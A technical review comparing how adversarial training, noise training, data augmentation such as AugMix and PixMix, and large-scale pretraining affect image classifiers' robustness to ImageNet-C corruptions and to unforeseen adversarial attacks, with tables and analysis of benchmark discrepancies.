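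| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

With L-infinity training, the average is 82.7% at a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% at 8/255, a common choice in research on attacks. So someone who tested only 8/255 would conclude that adversarial training does nothing for robustness to corruptions or slightly reduces it.

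This fits Laugros and colleagues' result fairly well. They drew the budget for each image at random from a range equivalent to about 1/255 to 13/255, with an average of 7/255. That is close to the budget at which Kireev and colleagues also find almost no change in average corruption accuracy. Rusak and colleagues don't give the budgets of the networks they tested, but their adversarially trained ResNet-50 labels only about 60% of clean images correctly, so its budget was clearly much too large for good corruption accuracy.

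The choice of dataset matters at least as much as the budget. With the right budget, the gain is about nine points on CIFAR-10 but less than one on ImageNet-100. A smaller budget would probably have prevented most of the losses in Rusak and colleagues' networks, but there is little reason to think it would have produced a substantial gain.

### Why fog and contrast get worse

Fog and contrast are the exceptions in every one of these studies that tested them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on both falls at every budget. The network with an L2 budget of 1 has a lower overall average than the ordinary network only because of these two corruptions. Without them, it would average 77.4% and the ordinary network 73.5%. On ImageNet-C, adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 45.8% to 5.8% on fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% on contrast. These two of the 15 corruptions account for about half of its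 total loss in accuracy, as they do for ResNet-152.

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the pattern through spatial frequency. Fourier analysis writes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves describe fine texture. In photographs the fine texture is usually faint, so an attacker limited to small changes can overwrite it, and a network under adversarial training learns to rely more on the broad shapes. Noise hides fine texture first and blur removes it, so both do less damage to a network that doesn't depend on it. Fog is a broad, smooth pattern, and reducing the contrast mostly changes the broad areas because they contain most of the image's variation, so both do more damage to a network that relies on those areas.

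The ImageNet results of Rusak and colleagues only partly fit this account. As expected, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 does better than the ordinary one on pixelation and JPEG compression, which both remove fine detail. Defocus blur also removes fine detail, but there the adversarially trained network's accuracy is 21.4%, compared with 38.7% for the ordinary one. Its lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because it also keeps a smaller fraction of that accuracy under defocus blur than the ordinary network does. It is also less accurate on all three kinds of noise. The improvement on noise and blur is therefore clear on CIFAR-10 and for the five broad classes, but not on the full ImageNet.

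Adversarial training may also lower accuracy on contrast for a simpler reason, which is that the corruption leaves little of the image to recognise. Kireev and colleagues measured how far each corruption moves an average CIFAR-10 image. For the five severities of contrast, the L2 distances are 2.80, 5.60, 6.71, 7.83 and 9.51. These distances fit a corruption that removes 25%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 85% of the difference between the image and a flat colour. The full difference would then be about 11.2, with only about 1.7 left at the strongest severity. Training with an L2 budget of 1 teaches the network to ignore any change of length 1, and at that severity a change of length 1.7 would be enough to turn the image into a flat colour. Fog also lowers contrast, so the same argument applies to it. But the argument can't explain why accuracy on contrast already drops by four points at a budget of 0.01.

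Fog is an exception for unforeseen attacks too. Kang and colleagues report that L2 training substantially improves robustness to every attack in their suite except Fog. In this case, the result on the fog corruption correctly predicts the result on the attack of the same name.

It predicts robustness to the other attacks less well. The next table compares the ImageNet-C results of Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50s with the attack results of Kaufmann and colleagues. The two sets of results come from different adversarially trained networks, so the comparison is rough.

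| Change in accuracy with adversarial training | ImageNet-C corruption, % | Optimized attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 53.4 to 56.3 | 0.0 to 39.7 |
| Pixel | 44.8 to 53.4 | 0.3 to 9.7 |
| Elastic | 45.2 to 45.4 | 4.4 to 11.9 |
| Snow | 32.5 to 24.4 | 0.1 to 15.4 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on the snow corruption by eight points but improves accuracy under the Snow attack more than under Pixel or Elastic. A developer who used the corruption results to decide whether to deploy the adversarially trained network would wrongly expect it to be less robust to the Snow attack.

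### Two very different best budgets

Kireev and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both use ImageNet-100, so we can compare their best L2 budgets directly. Kireev and colleagues tried budgets of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and either 0.05 or 0.1 worked best. Kang and colleagues' best budget was 2,400, which is about 9.4 on the same colour scale, or roughly 90 to 190 times as large.

To compare different image sizes, divide each budget by the square root of the number of colour values. This gives the typical change to one value if the attacker spreads the budget evenly:

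| Score to maximize | Best L2 budget (0 to 1 scale) | Typical change per colour value (0 to 255 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C accuracy | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100 corruption accuracy | 0.05 or 0.1 | 0.03 or 0.07 |
| mUAR on ImageNet-100 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| UA2 on ImageNet | 5 (largest of the three above) | 3.3 |

The two ImageNet-100 studies differ in their networks and training procedures. Kang and colleagues also draw a random attack size below the budget, so their average attack size is half what the table shows. Neither difference comes close to explaining a factor of 90. In the six-model comparison, the ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 has a much worse mCE than the ordinary ResNet-50, which also suggests that a budget chosen for unforeseen attacks is far too large for corruptions.

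Kireev and colleagues expect such a difference because their corruptions are average-case, not worst-case. Training against an Lp attack does not give much robustness beyond the budget used, but a network trained with an L2 budget of 0.1 becomes much more accurate on Gaussian noise that moves CIFAR-10 images by 2.2 to 5.3. Kireev and colleagues suggest that training pushes the decision boundary outward in many directions at once, as Ford and colleagues' geometric argument would predict. If so, a small budget is enough for much of the benefit on corruptions, and a larger one mainly lowers accuracy further on clean images, fog and contrast.

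A developer who wants some of both kinds of robustness could choose a small budget. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training at 1/255 raises corruption accuracy by eight points. On ImageNet-100, it more than doubles the mUAR and probably leaves corruption accuracy about the same, since no L-infinity budget changed it much. These results come from different networks, so this compromise is a reasonable guess that has not been measured.

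### Training on noise instead

Adding random noise to the training images is a cheaper alternative. Rusak and colleagues took a finished ResNet-50 and continued its training with strong Gaussian noise ($\sigma=0.5$) on half of the images. They also developed adversarial noise training, in which a second, small network learns to generate the most harmful noise it can. If $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\phi$ for the noise generator's, the objective is

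$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker picks a separate $\delta$ for each image. Here the generator learns only a distribution $p_\phi$, and the noise on each image is a random draw from it. In the basic version, the noise on each pixel is independent of the noise on neighbouring pixels. Such noise is closer to an especially harmful common corruption than to an attack.

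The next table compares these networks with the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The Lp attacks have very small budgets, 0.12 for L2 and 0.001 for L-infinity.

| ResNet-50 accuracy, % | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise training | 49.4 | 47.1 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial noise training | 51.1 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
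| Adversarial training | 29.1 | 32.0 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Noise training improves accuracy on corruptions that aren't noise and barely lowers clean accuracy. It also improves accuracy under both attacks by roughly eight to ten points. But an L-infinity budget of 0.001 is only a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so rounding would remove the attack if the picture were saved as an ordinary 8-bit image. Rusak and colleagues ran the attacks only to check that noise training does no harm.

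Adversarial noise training also improves tolerance of random noise far more than robustness to attacks. Rusak and colleagues measured how long a Gaussian noise vector must be before the network mislabels the typical image. The length rose from 39.0 for the ordinary network to 136.7 for the network trained on adversarial noise, a factor of 3.5. Under the flat-boundary picture, the nearest errors would move away by the same factor, so an L2 attack of size 0.12 would have as much effect as one of size 0.034 on the ordinary network. Interpolating between the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images and its accuracy at 0.12 gives an expected accuracy of about 64%. The actual accuracy was 50.1%, so the flat-boundary picture correctly predicts an improvement but considerably overestimates it.

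Noise training can also fail in a way that adversarial training doesn't. Gaussian noise vectors nearly all have about the same length, so a network that sees only noisy images learns about a thin shell around each image and little about the space inside it. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the attacker can search the whole ball. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues trained a network on images that all had noise with $\sigma=0.05$, and its loss was higher on images with less noise than on those near the training level. On the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, a network trained only on noisy images is 46.7% accurate, slightly worse than an ordinary one. Leaving half of the training images clean raises this to 55.2%, well above any of the paper's adversarially trained networks without other augmentation. Some of that gain, however, is on noise corruptions that resemble the training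 noise.

The one useful result for unforeseen attacks comes from a milder method, which adds Gaussian noise only to small patches of the training images. Kang and colleagues report that it raises a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 16.2, and Rusak and colleagues list its ImageNet-C accuracy as 43.6%, about four points above the ordinary network. Both kinds of robustness improve, but mUAR rises much less than it does under adversarial training with even the smallest Lp budget. The UAR for Fog rises from 15.8 to 23.9, so the method helps against the one attack where L2 training doesn't. The UAR for Snow falls slightly.

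### Perceptual adversarial training

Lp norms are a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance, although a person would barely notice it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore train against an attacker whose budget limits an estimate of visible difference. The estimate, called LPIPS, compares the responses $\phi_l$ of a neural network's layers to the two pictures:

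$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

The weights $\alpha_l$ come from people's judgements of which pictures look alike. The hope is that a network robust to every change that looks small will also withstand attacks its developer didn't think of.

Kireev and colleagues tested the fast version of this method on corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, with a budget tuned for corruptions, its accuracies at the five severities average 82.4%, slightly below L2 training (though their summary table lists 80.6%). On ImageNet-100, they used the network that Laidlaw and colleagues had built to withstand attacks. Its accuracy is 71.5% on clean images and 45.2% on corrupted ones, compared with 86.6% and 47.5% for an ordinary network. It is less accurate than the ordinary network at the three milder severities but more accurate at the two strongest, with 29.1% against 25.4% at the highest.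 Its accuracy falls less as the corruptions get stronger, but it starts so much lower that its average is still below the ordinary network's. The comparison somewhat favours the perceptual method, since its network is a ResNet-50 and the ordinary one is a smaller ResNet-18.

Searching for images within an LPIPS budget is slow, so Kireev and colleagues perturb the network's internal activations directly, without requiring that a real image could produce them. Training this way on CIFAR-10 takes 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for the fast perceptual method and 0.8 for ordinary training. With a budget tuned for corruptions, the trained networks are 84.1% accurate on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, slightly better than L2 training on both. The CIFAR-10 network also withstands an LPIPS attack better than the ordinary, L2-trained and fast perceptual networks do. The same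 network therefore improves on both corruptions and a non-Lp attack, but that attack closely resembles the one used in training, so the result is weak evidence about robustness to attacks that use snow or wood grain.

Perceptual training for robustness to unforeseen attacks seems to have the same trade-off as Lp training. In Li and colleagues' list of 16 defences, the perceptually trained network that did best under attack was far less accurate on shifted images than the defences built for corruptions. That network also used variational regularization, which penalizes very different responses to perturbed copies of the same image.

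## Does data augmentation improve both?

Data augmentation means training a network on randomly altered copies of its training images, without an attacker choosing the alterations. The augmentations below that were tested on both corruptions and unforeseen attacks improve robustness to both, though sometimes only slightly. They help much less against unforeseen attacks than adversarial training does, and the augmentations that help most on corruptions aren't the ones that help most against attacks.

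### How AugMix and PixMix alter an image

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, makes three altered copies of a photograph and averages them. For each copy, the program picks one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. It applies them one after another with random strength. Then it draws three random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, takes the weighted average of the copies, and blends that average with the original photograph using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1:

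$$x_{\text{AugMix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognizable. Averaging the outputs of several short chains and mixing in the original gives variety without changing the image too much. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

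AugMix also changes the training loss. The program makes two altered versions of each image, and the network predicts label probabilities for the original ($p_1$) and the two versions ($p_2$ and $p_3$). If $M$ is the average of the three predictions, the loss gains a term proportional to

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,M\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The term is zero when the three predictions agree, so it penalizes a network that changes its mind about an altered picture.

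Each part of AugMix reduces error on CIFAR-10-C. An ordinary network's error rate is 26.9%. Training on single random chains of augmentations lowers it to 17.0%, mixing the chains lowers it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowers it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowers a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and slightly improves clean accuracy.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes photographs with pictures from a set of 14,230 fractals, collected from an art website, and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate a particular neuron in a network. It first applies a simple operation to the photograph with a probability of one half, then runs zero to four rounds of mixing. Each round takes either a newly altered copy of the photograph or one of the collected pictures, and adds it to the current image or multiplies the two, with random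 weights. The label stays the same, so the network has to recognize a bird, for example, through a layer of fractal patterns.

PixMix lowers a ResNet-50's mCE from 78.2 to 65.8, again with slightly better clean accuracy. The three noise corruptions, out of 15 corruptions in total, account for 44% of that improvement. The four corruptions with a counterpart in UA2 (snow, elastic, pixelation and JPEG) account for only 19%.

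### Corruption results beside attack results

Stylized ImageNet repaints training photographs in the style of other pictures, which makes texture a less reliable clue to the label. Patch Gaussian adds noise to small patches of the image. DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a network with random errors in its weights. Mixup and CutMix combine two photographs and blend their labels in proportion. MoEx also blends labels, but it replaces the mean and standard deviation of one image's features inside the network with those of another.

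The ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, 78.2 or 80.6, depending on the paper, so the table gives each method's change in mCE from the ordinary network in the same paper. The changes for AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup come from Kaufmann and colleagues, and the other three come from the PixMix paper. The mUAR values come from Kang and colleagues.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Change in mCE (negative is better) | mUAR (earlier version) | UA2 (2023 version) |
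|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 13.2 | 1.6 or 1.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | −7.3 | 14.6 | – |
| Patch Gaussian | – | 16.2 | – |
| AugMix | −11.0 | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | −15.6 | – | 3.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | – | – | 1.8 |
| Mixup | −7.5 | – | 4.8 |
| CutMix | −0.4 | – | 6.0 |
| MoEx | – | – | 6.0 |
| PixMix | −12.4 | – | – |

Kaufmann and colleagues give the ordinary network a UA2 of 1.0 in the table that lists CutMix, MoEx and the combined network, but 1.6 in their other tables. The ordinary network's accuracies on the eight attacks average 1.6, so the 1.0 is probably a mistake or comes from another run. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix adds 0.8 points if the correct figure is 1.0, and 0.2 if it is 1.6. The combination scores lower than either method alone, and the paper doesn't explain why.

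CutMix hardly changes the mCE, but it raises UA2 more than AugMix or DeepAugment does. In Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues' tests of four networks on CIFAR-10-C, it raised the average error from 29.0% to 30.3%, although *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as consistently improving robustness. Almost two thirds of CutMix's gain in UA2 comes from two attacks, Elastic, where accuracy rises from 4.4% to 17.9%, and Wood, where it rises from 6.3% to 15.5%. Accuracy against JPEG and Kaleidoscope remains close to zero.

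The three methods with the highest UA2 in the table all blend labels, while AugMix and DeepAugment leave them unchanged. Blended labels may teach the network to change its prediction gradually between images, which would make it harder to attack. Or they may only make the gradient less useful to PGD, so that the attack misses errors a better search would find. DINOv2's apparent robustness to the L-infinity attack disappeared under stronger searches, and a UA2 of 6 for a network without adversarial training could shrink too.

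### Why AugMix looks strong in one version and weak in the other

AugMix raises the mUAR by 10 points but UA2 by only 1.9. Part of this difference comes from the units, because the mUAR divides accuracies by reference accuracies. Without that division, average accuracy is about 9% for the ordinary network and 16% for AugMix, a gain of about 7 points. Proportionally, AugMix gains more on UA2, the 2023 version's metric, where its score is 2.2 times the ordinary network's, compared with 1.8 times on the earlier mUAR.

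It does look weaker in 2023 compared with adversarial training, though. Its gain in mUAR is 27% as large as that of the best L2-trained network, but its gain in UA2 is only 15% as large.

The change of attacks may explain only part of the difference. L1 and Fog, which are only in the earlier suite, account for almost half of AugMix's total gain there. But on the four attacks that both versions score (Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor), AugMix still raises average UAR from 10.9 to 19.1. AugMix could be unusually poor against the four new attacks, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel, but Kaufmann and colleagues don't break down its UA2 by attack in their tables.

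The distortion sizes probably matter more. Kang and colleagues set the smallest size for each attack so low that an adversarially trained network loses almost no accuracy. A network can therefore get a respectable UAR by withstanding attacks only at the smallest sizes. For Snow, AugMix's rise from 11.9 to 24.7 amounts to 52 extra points of accuracy, summed over the six sizes, and all of them could come from the two smallest. UA2 uses a single medium size for each attack, so it doesn't measure whether a network withstands slightly weaker ones. At that medium size, the ordinary ResNet-50 has at most 6.3% accuracy against any of the eight attacks.

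The attacker's goal also differs. The earlier attacks must produce one particular wrong label, so the network might have to label a picture of a chow as a teapot. In the 2023 attacks, any wrong label is enough, including a similar breed of dog. Kang and colleagues also ignore the network's scores for the 900 classes outside ImageNet-100, which removes most of the similar breeds. AugMix may make it harder to get a dog labeled as a teapot without making it much harder to get it labeled as another breed.

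The lower scores in 2023 are probably not due to more thorough optimization. Kang and colleagues ran their attacks for 200 steps, while Kaufmann and colleagues ran the eight attacks for 80 to 100, but Kang and colleagues' results hardly changed when they repeated their tests with only 50 steps. Kaufmann and colleagues vary the distortion size, but neither paper tests the same AugMix network on both versions of the benchmark, so we can't tell how much the attacks, the sizes and the attacker's goal each contribute. The two versions also don't conflict over which augmentation is best, because AugMix is the only one tested on both.

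### Augmentations help most on what they resemble

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that gains on ImageNet-C may not carry over to other corruptions. They built a feature space in which transformations that change pictures in similar ways lie close together. In this space, they measured the Minimal Sample Distance, which is roughly the distance from a corruption to the nearest alteration that an augmentation can produce. Smaller distances correlated strongly with better performance on the corruption by networks trained with that augmentation. When they tested new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, networks trained with recent augmentation methods were significantly less robust.

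A developer can therefore lower the mCE without making a network robust in general. Suppose training on noise halves a network's corruption error on the three noise corruptions, from 80 to 40, and doesn't change it on the other 12. The mCE falls by 8 points, more than Stylized ImageNet achieves.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues tested many methods on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄, Mintun and colleagues' benchmark of different corruptions. One mCE point corresponds to about 0.8 points of plain error, so the two columns are roughly comparable.

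| Version of ResNet-50 | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.2 | 61.0 |
| Speckle noise training | 72.7 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial noise training | 67.0 | 61.0 |
| AugMix, without the consistency term | 71.0 | 56.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 70.9 | 57.6 |
| Mixup | 72.7 | 55.0 |
| PixMix | 65.8 | 44.3 |

Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training improves the mCE by 11 points but has no effect on the new corruptions. Training with speckle noise, one of the corruptions ImageNet-C supplies for tuning, makes the network slightly worse on them. AugMix and Mixup keep most or all of their advantage on the new corruptions.

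PixMix gains even more on the new corruptions than on the old ones, but this may not reflect general robustness, because its largest gains are on corruptions that cover a picture with regular patterns. Its error is 48% on concentric sine waves, compared with 86% for the ordinary network, and 47% on waves of a single frequency, compared with 80%. On refraction, which distorts the picture, the error falls only from 48% to 44%. The fractals and feature visualizations in PixMix's training images are also patterns, so these results fit Mintun and colleagues' finding.

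For attacks, resemblance is a weaker guide. An augmentation that looks like random snow would show the network typical snow, whereas the attacker looks for the rare arrangement of flakes that causes an error. The UARs that Kang and colleagues report for each attack show how uneven the benefit can be:

| UAR of ResNet-50 | Ordinary | Stylized ImageNet | Patch Gaussian | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
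| *With an ImageNet-C counterpart* | | | | |
| Elastic | 24.9 | 26.0 | 28.2 | 38.8 |
| Fog | 15.8 | 16.2 | 23.9 | 28.6 |
| Snow | 11.9 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 24.7 |
| JPEG | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| *Without one* | | | | |
| L1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Gabor | 4.9 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 11.1 |

In some of these results, the augmentation helps against an attack that resembles it. Patch Gaussian helps against L1, which changes scattered colour values much as noise does, and Stylized ImageNet helps most against Gabor, which covers the picture in texture. But Patch Gaussian helps even more against Fog, which looks nothing like noise.

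AugMix's average gain is about 10 points both for the four attacks with a counterpart in ImageNet-C and for the two without. If augmentations mainly taught networks to handle the distortions in ImageNet-C, the gain should be larger for the first group. JPEG shows most clearly that a gain on a corruption may not carry over to the matching attack. AugMix lowers the corruption error on JPEG compression from 80 to 69, but none of the three augmentations improves the UAR for the JPEG attack.

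An attack with no counterpart in ImageNet-C may still resemble a corruption found elsewhere. Wood, for example, overlays concentric sine waves on the image, much like the corruption on which PixMix gains most. PixMix might therefore do well against Wood, but a developer who looked only at ImageNet-C couldn't anticipate this.

### PixMix combined with adversarial training

Kaufmann and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with PixMix, with L-infinity adversarial training, and with both. Their adversarial training used TRADES, a variant that keeps predictions on clean and attacked images similar.

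| Training | Network | Clean accuracy, % | UA2 on CIFAR-10, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix | WRN-40-2 | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | WRN-28-10 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L-infinity, 4/255, with PixMix | WRN-28-10 | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L-infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | WRN-28-10 | 87.1 | 47.4 |

The network trained only with PixMix has a much narrower architecture than the others, so its 15.0 isn't strictly comparable with their scores or with the ordinary network's 7.4. The networks trained with and without PixMix at the same budget share an architecture, so comparing them is fair. PixMix adds 7.8 points of UA2 at the smaller budget and 6.0 at the larger one.

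PixMix also raises clean accuracy at both budgets, whereas a larger budget lowers it. Compared with doubling the budget to 8/255, adding PixMix at 4/255 gives a better UA2 and seven points more accuracy on clean images.

Higher clean accuracy explains little of the gain from PixMix. At 4/255, the network without PixMix keeps 42% of its clean accuracy under attack. If the PixMix network kept the same share of its 91.4% clean accuracy, its UA2 would be about 38 instead of 45.

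The two methods may work well together because they cover different changes to an image. Adversarial training covers worst-case changes of up to 4/255 here to each colour value, while PixMix covers visible patterns too large for that limit. Several of the benchmark's attacks combine the two by laying a visible pattern over the image and then adjusting it to cause an error. If this explains the gain, it should be larger for Wood or Kaleidoscope than for Elastic, which adds no pattern, but the average score can't confirm this.

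PixMix alone improves both kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues found that it lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.4% to 9.5% and raises accuracy under a small L-infinity attack (2/255) from 8.7% to 17.9%. Kaufmann and colleagues' combined network is a good candidate for doing well on both, but they don't report its accuracy on corruptions. It is also uncertain whether the result would carry over to ImageNet, where PixMix and all the other augmentations in Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues' main comparison have zero accuracy under the same attack.

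### Augmentations chosen to cause errors

Another way to combine the two ideas is to let an attacker choose the augmentation. *AugMax* (2021) modifies AugMix in this way. The program still picks the operations at random, but it searches for the mixing weights that most increase the network's loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{m,\,w}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{AugMix}}(m,w)),y\big)\Big]$$

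The paper presents AugMax as more robust than AugMix, which was already the state of the art on corruptions. Kaufmann and colleagues don't list AugMax among their models, so its UA2 is unknown.

There is reason to expect only a modest effect on UA2. The attacker in AugMax controls just three independent numbers for each image, because the three weights $w_i$ must add up to 1. With so few numbers, optimizing them gains the attacker little over choosing them at random. Training on the worst mixture of a few rotated and shifted copies also doesn't prepare a network for an attack like Snow, which has a setting for every flake.

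Meta Noise Generation achieves a higher UA2 than either PixMix combination. In this method, a second network learns which perturbations to add to the training images so that the classifier will withstand several kinds of Lp attack at once. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 51.1 for the method, compared with 39.8 for ordinary L-infinity training at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 88.9% compared with 86.5%. But the method is designed around Lp attacks, so it is closer to adversarial training than to AugMix, and Kaufmann and colleagues left testing it on the full ImageNet to future work.

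## Do larger models and more pretraining improve both?

Larger models and more pretraining usually improve both kinds of robustness, though some of the gains on unforeseen attacks are small or uncertain. Pretraining means training a network on a large, general collection of images before adapting it to the final task. Developers tend to give their largest networks the most data and the newest training methods, so it is hard to tell whether size, data or training method helped. The best evidence comes from comparing networks that differ in as few of these ways as possible.

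### A billion extra photographs

For the earlier version of the attack benchmark, Kang and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, with and without pretraining on about a billion Instagram photographs. The photographs' hashtags served as rough labels.

| Network | Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, % | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 84.1 | 12.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.6 | 12.0 |
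| ResNet-50 | 94.2 | 13.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.9 | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on a billion images | 97.1 | 19.0 |

Model size alone makes little difference to mUAR here. SqueezeNet was designed to match AlexNet with a fiftieth of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), yet its mUAR is within a point of that of the much larger ResNeXt-101.

Pretraining raises mUAR by 5.6 points, but the gain varies widely between attacks. UAR rises by 12.1 points for Fog, 7.9 for Snow and 7.6 for L1, but by less than 3 for Elastic and Gabor and by 0.1 for JPEG. A billion photographs must include many of fog and snow, which may explain the first two gains but not the one for L1. The average gain is 5.8 points for the four attacks with a counterpart in ImageNet-C and 5.2 for the two without, so the benefit doesn't seem to be concentrated in the distortions that ImageNet-C covers.

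Kang and colleagues say that more data "helps tremendously" on ImageNet-C, citing a 2019 study by Orhan of the same family of pretrained ResNeXt networks, but conclude that it helps only somewhat on their own attacks. AugMix, which needs no extra images, raises the mUAR of the smaller ResNet-50 by 10 points, almost twice as much as the billion images add to ResNeXt-101.

### ConvNeXt at matched sizes

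In the 2023 version of their paper, Kaufmann and colleagues compared two generations of ConvNeXt at three sizes. Dünkel and colleagues tested most of the same designs on generated images with changes in weather and style. The table gives each model's error on these images as a percentage of AlexNet's, as in mCE. Like ImageNet-C's images, these were not optimized against the classifier.

| Parameters | UA2, V1 | UA2, V2 | Error on weather and style changes, V1 | Error on weather and style changes, V2 |
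|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 | 39.3 | – |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 | 35.4 | 29.7 |

V2 does better than V1 on both tests wherever the table allows a comparison. Its clean accuracy is also higher, but only by 0.9 to 1.5 points, which doesn't seem to explain the whole gain in UA2. The smallest V2 has about the same UA2 as the V1 with three times as many parameters, even though its clean accuracy is slightly lower (83.0% against 83.8%).

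V2 adds self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled photographs, and a new normalization layer, which rescales signals inside the network. No model in the comparison has only one of these changes, so the gain could come from either one or from the combination.

Making the networks larger brings diminishing returns. Going from 28 to 89 million parameters adds 4.6 points of UA2 to V1, and going on to 198 million adds only 0.9. V2 keeps improving for longer, with gains of 5.1 and 4.2 points over the same steps, but ConvNeXt-V2-huge, with about 660 million parameters, has a UA2 of only 17.7. (The paper's text gives 19.1 for this network, but its accuracies on the eight attacks average 17.7.)

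Extra labelled data also did little for UA2. A ConvNeXt-V2-large with additional training on the full ImageNet collection, which has roughly ten times as many images as the usual 1,000-class set, has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 85.8% without that training. Its UA2 is 19.2, compared with 19.1. This is a single pair, and the two networks may differ in other ways.

### DINOv2 and a search that stalls

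The highest UA2 in the 2023 paper, 27.7, belongs to DINOv2 ViT-large, a transformer with about 300 million parameters and self-supervised pretraining on 142 million selected images. It had no adversarial training, yet it scores higher than the best adversarially trained network in the main results, a ViT-base with 25.8. (A table of highlights in the same paper gives DINOv2 a UA2 of 27.2 and an L-infinity accuracy of 27.7. Both look like misprints, since its accuracies on the eight attacks average 27.7.)

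However, two stronger searches from AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's accuracy under the L-infinity attack to zero. One shortens its steps when progress stalls, and the other targets particular wrong labels. Kaufmann and colleagues ran both at three budgets and included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Budget | DINOv2, PGD, % | DINOv2, adaptive steps, % | DINOv2, both searches, % | ResNet-50, PGD, % | ResNet-50, both searches, % |
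|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| 4/255 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 33.8 |
| 8/255 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 18.4 |

A larger perturbation budget allows every altered image that a smaller one does and many more, so an effective attack should find errors on more images as the budget grows. This happens with the ResNet-50, whose accuracy under PGD falls by half between 2/255 and 8/255, but DINOv2's accuracy falls by only 2.3 points. If the surviving images were really safe, most of them would have to be more than 8/255 from their nearest error, even though DINOv2 was never trained against attacks.

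More likely, PGD gets stuck near these images, whatever the budget. When a network is extremely confident, for example, the loss can be almost flat around an image, so the gradient gives PGD no useful direction. Steps that are too long can also make PGD jump back and forth without making progress. In either case, a larger budget doesn't help. The stronger searches support this explanation, since adapting only the step length reduces accuracy to 1% or less at every budget.

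The UA2 attacks also rely on PGD, so DINOv2's score may be too high for the same reason. Its JPEG result is the most doubtful, because the JPEG attack behaves much like an L-infinity attack. If a better search reduced DINOv2's accuracy against JPEG from 14.3% to zero and the other results stayed the same, its UA2 would fall from 27.7 to 25.9. If PGD overstated accuracy on all eight attacks by up to 15.3 points, as it did for the L-infinity attack, its UA2 would be about 12.7, well below ConvNeXt-V2-large's 19.2.

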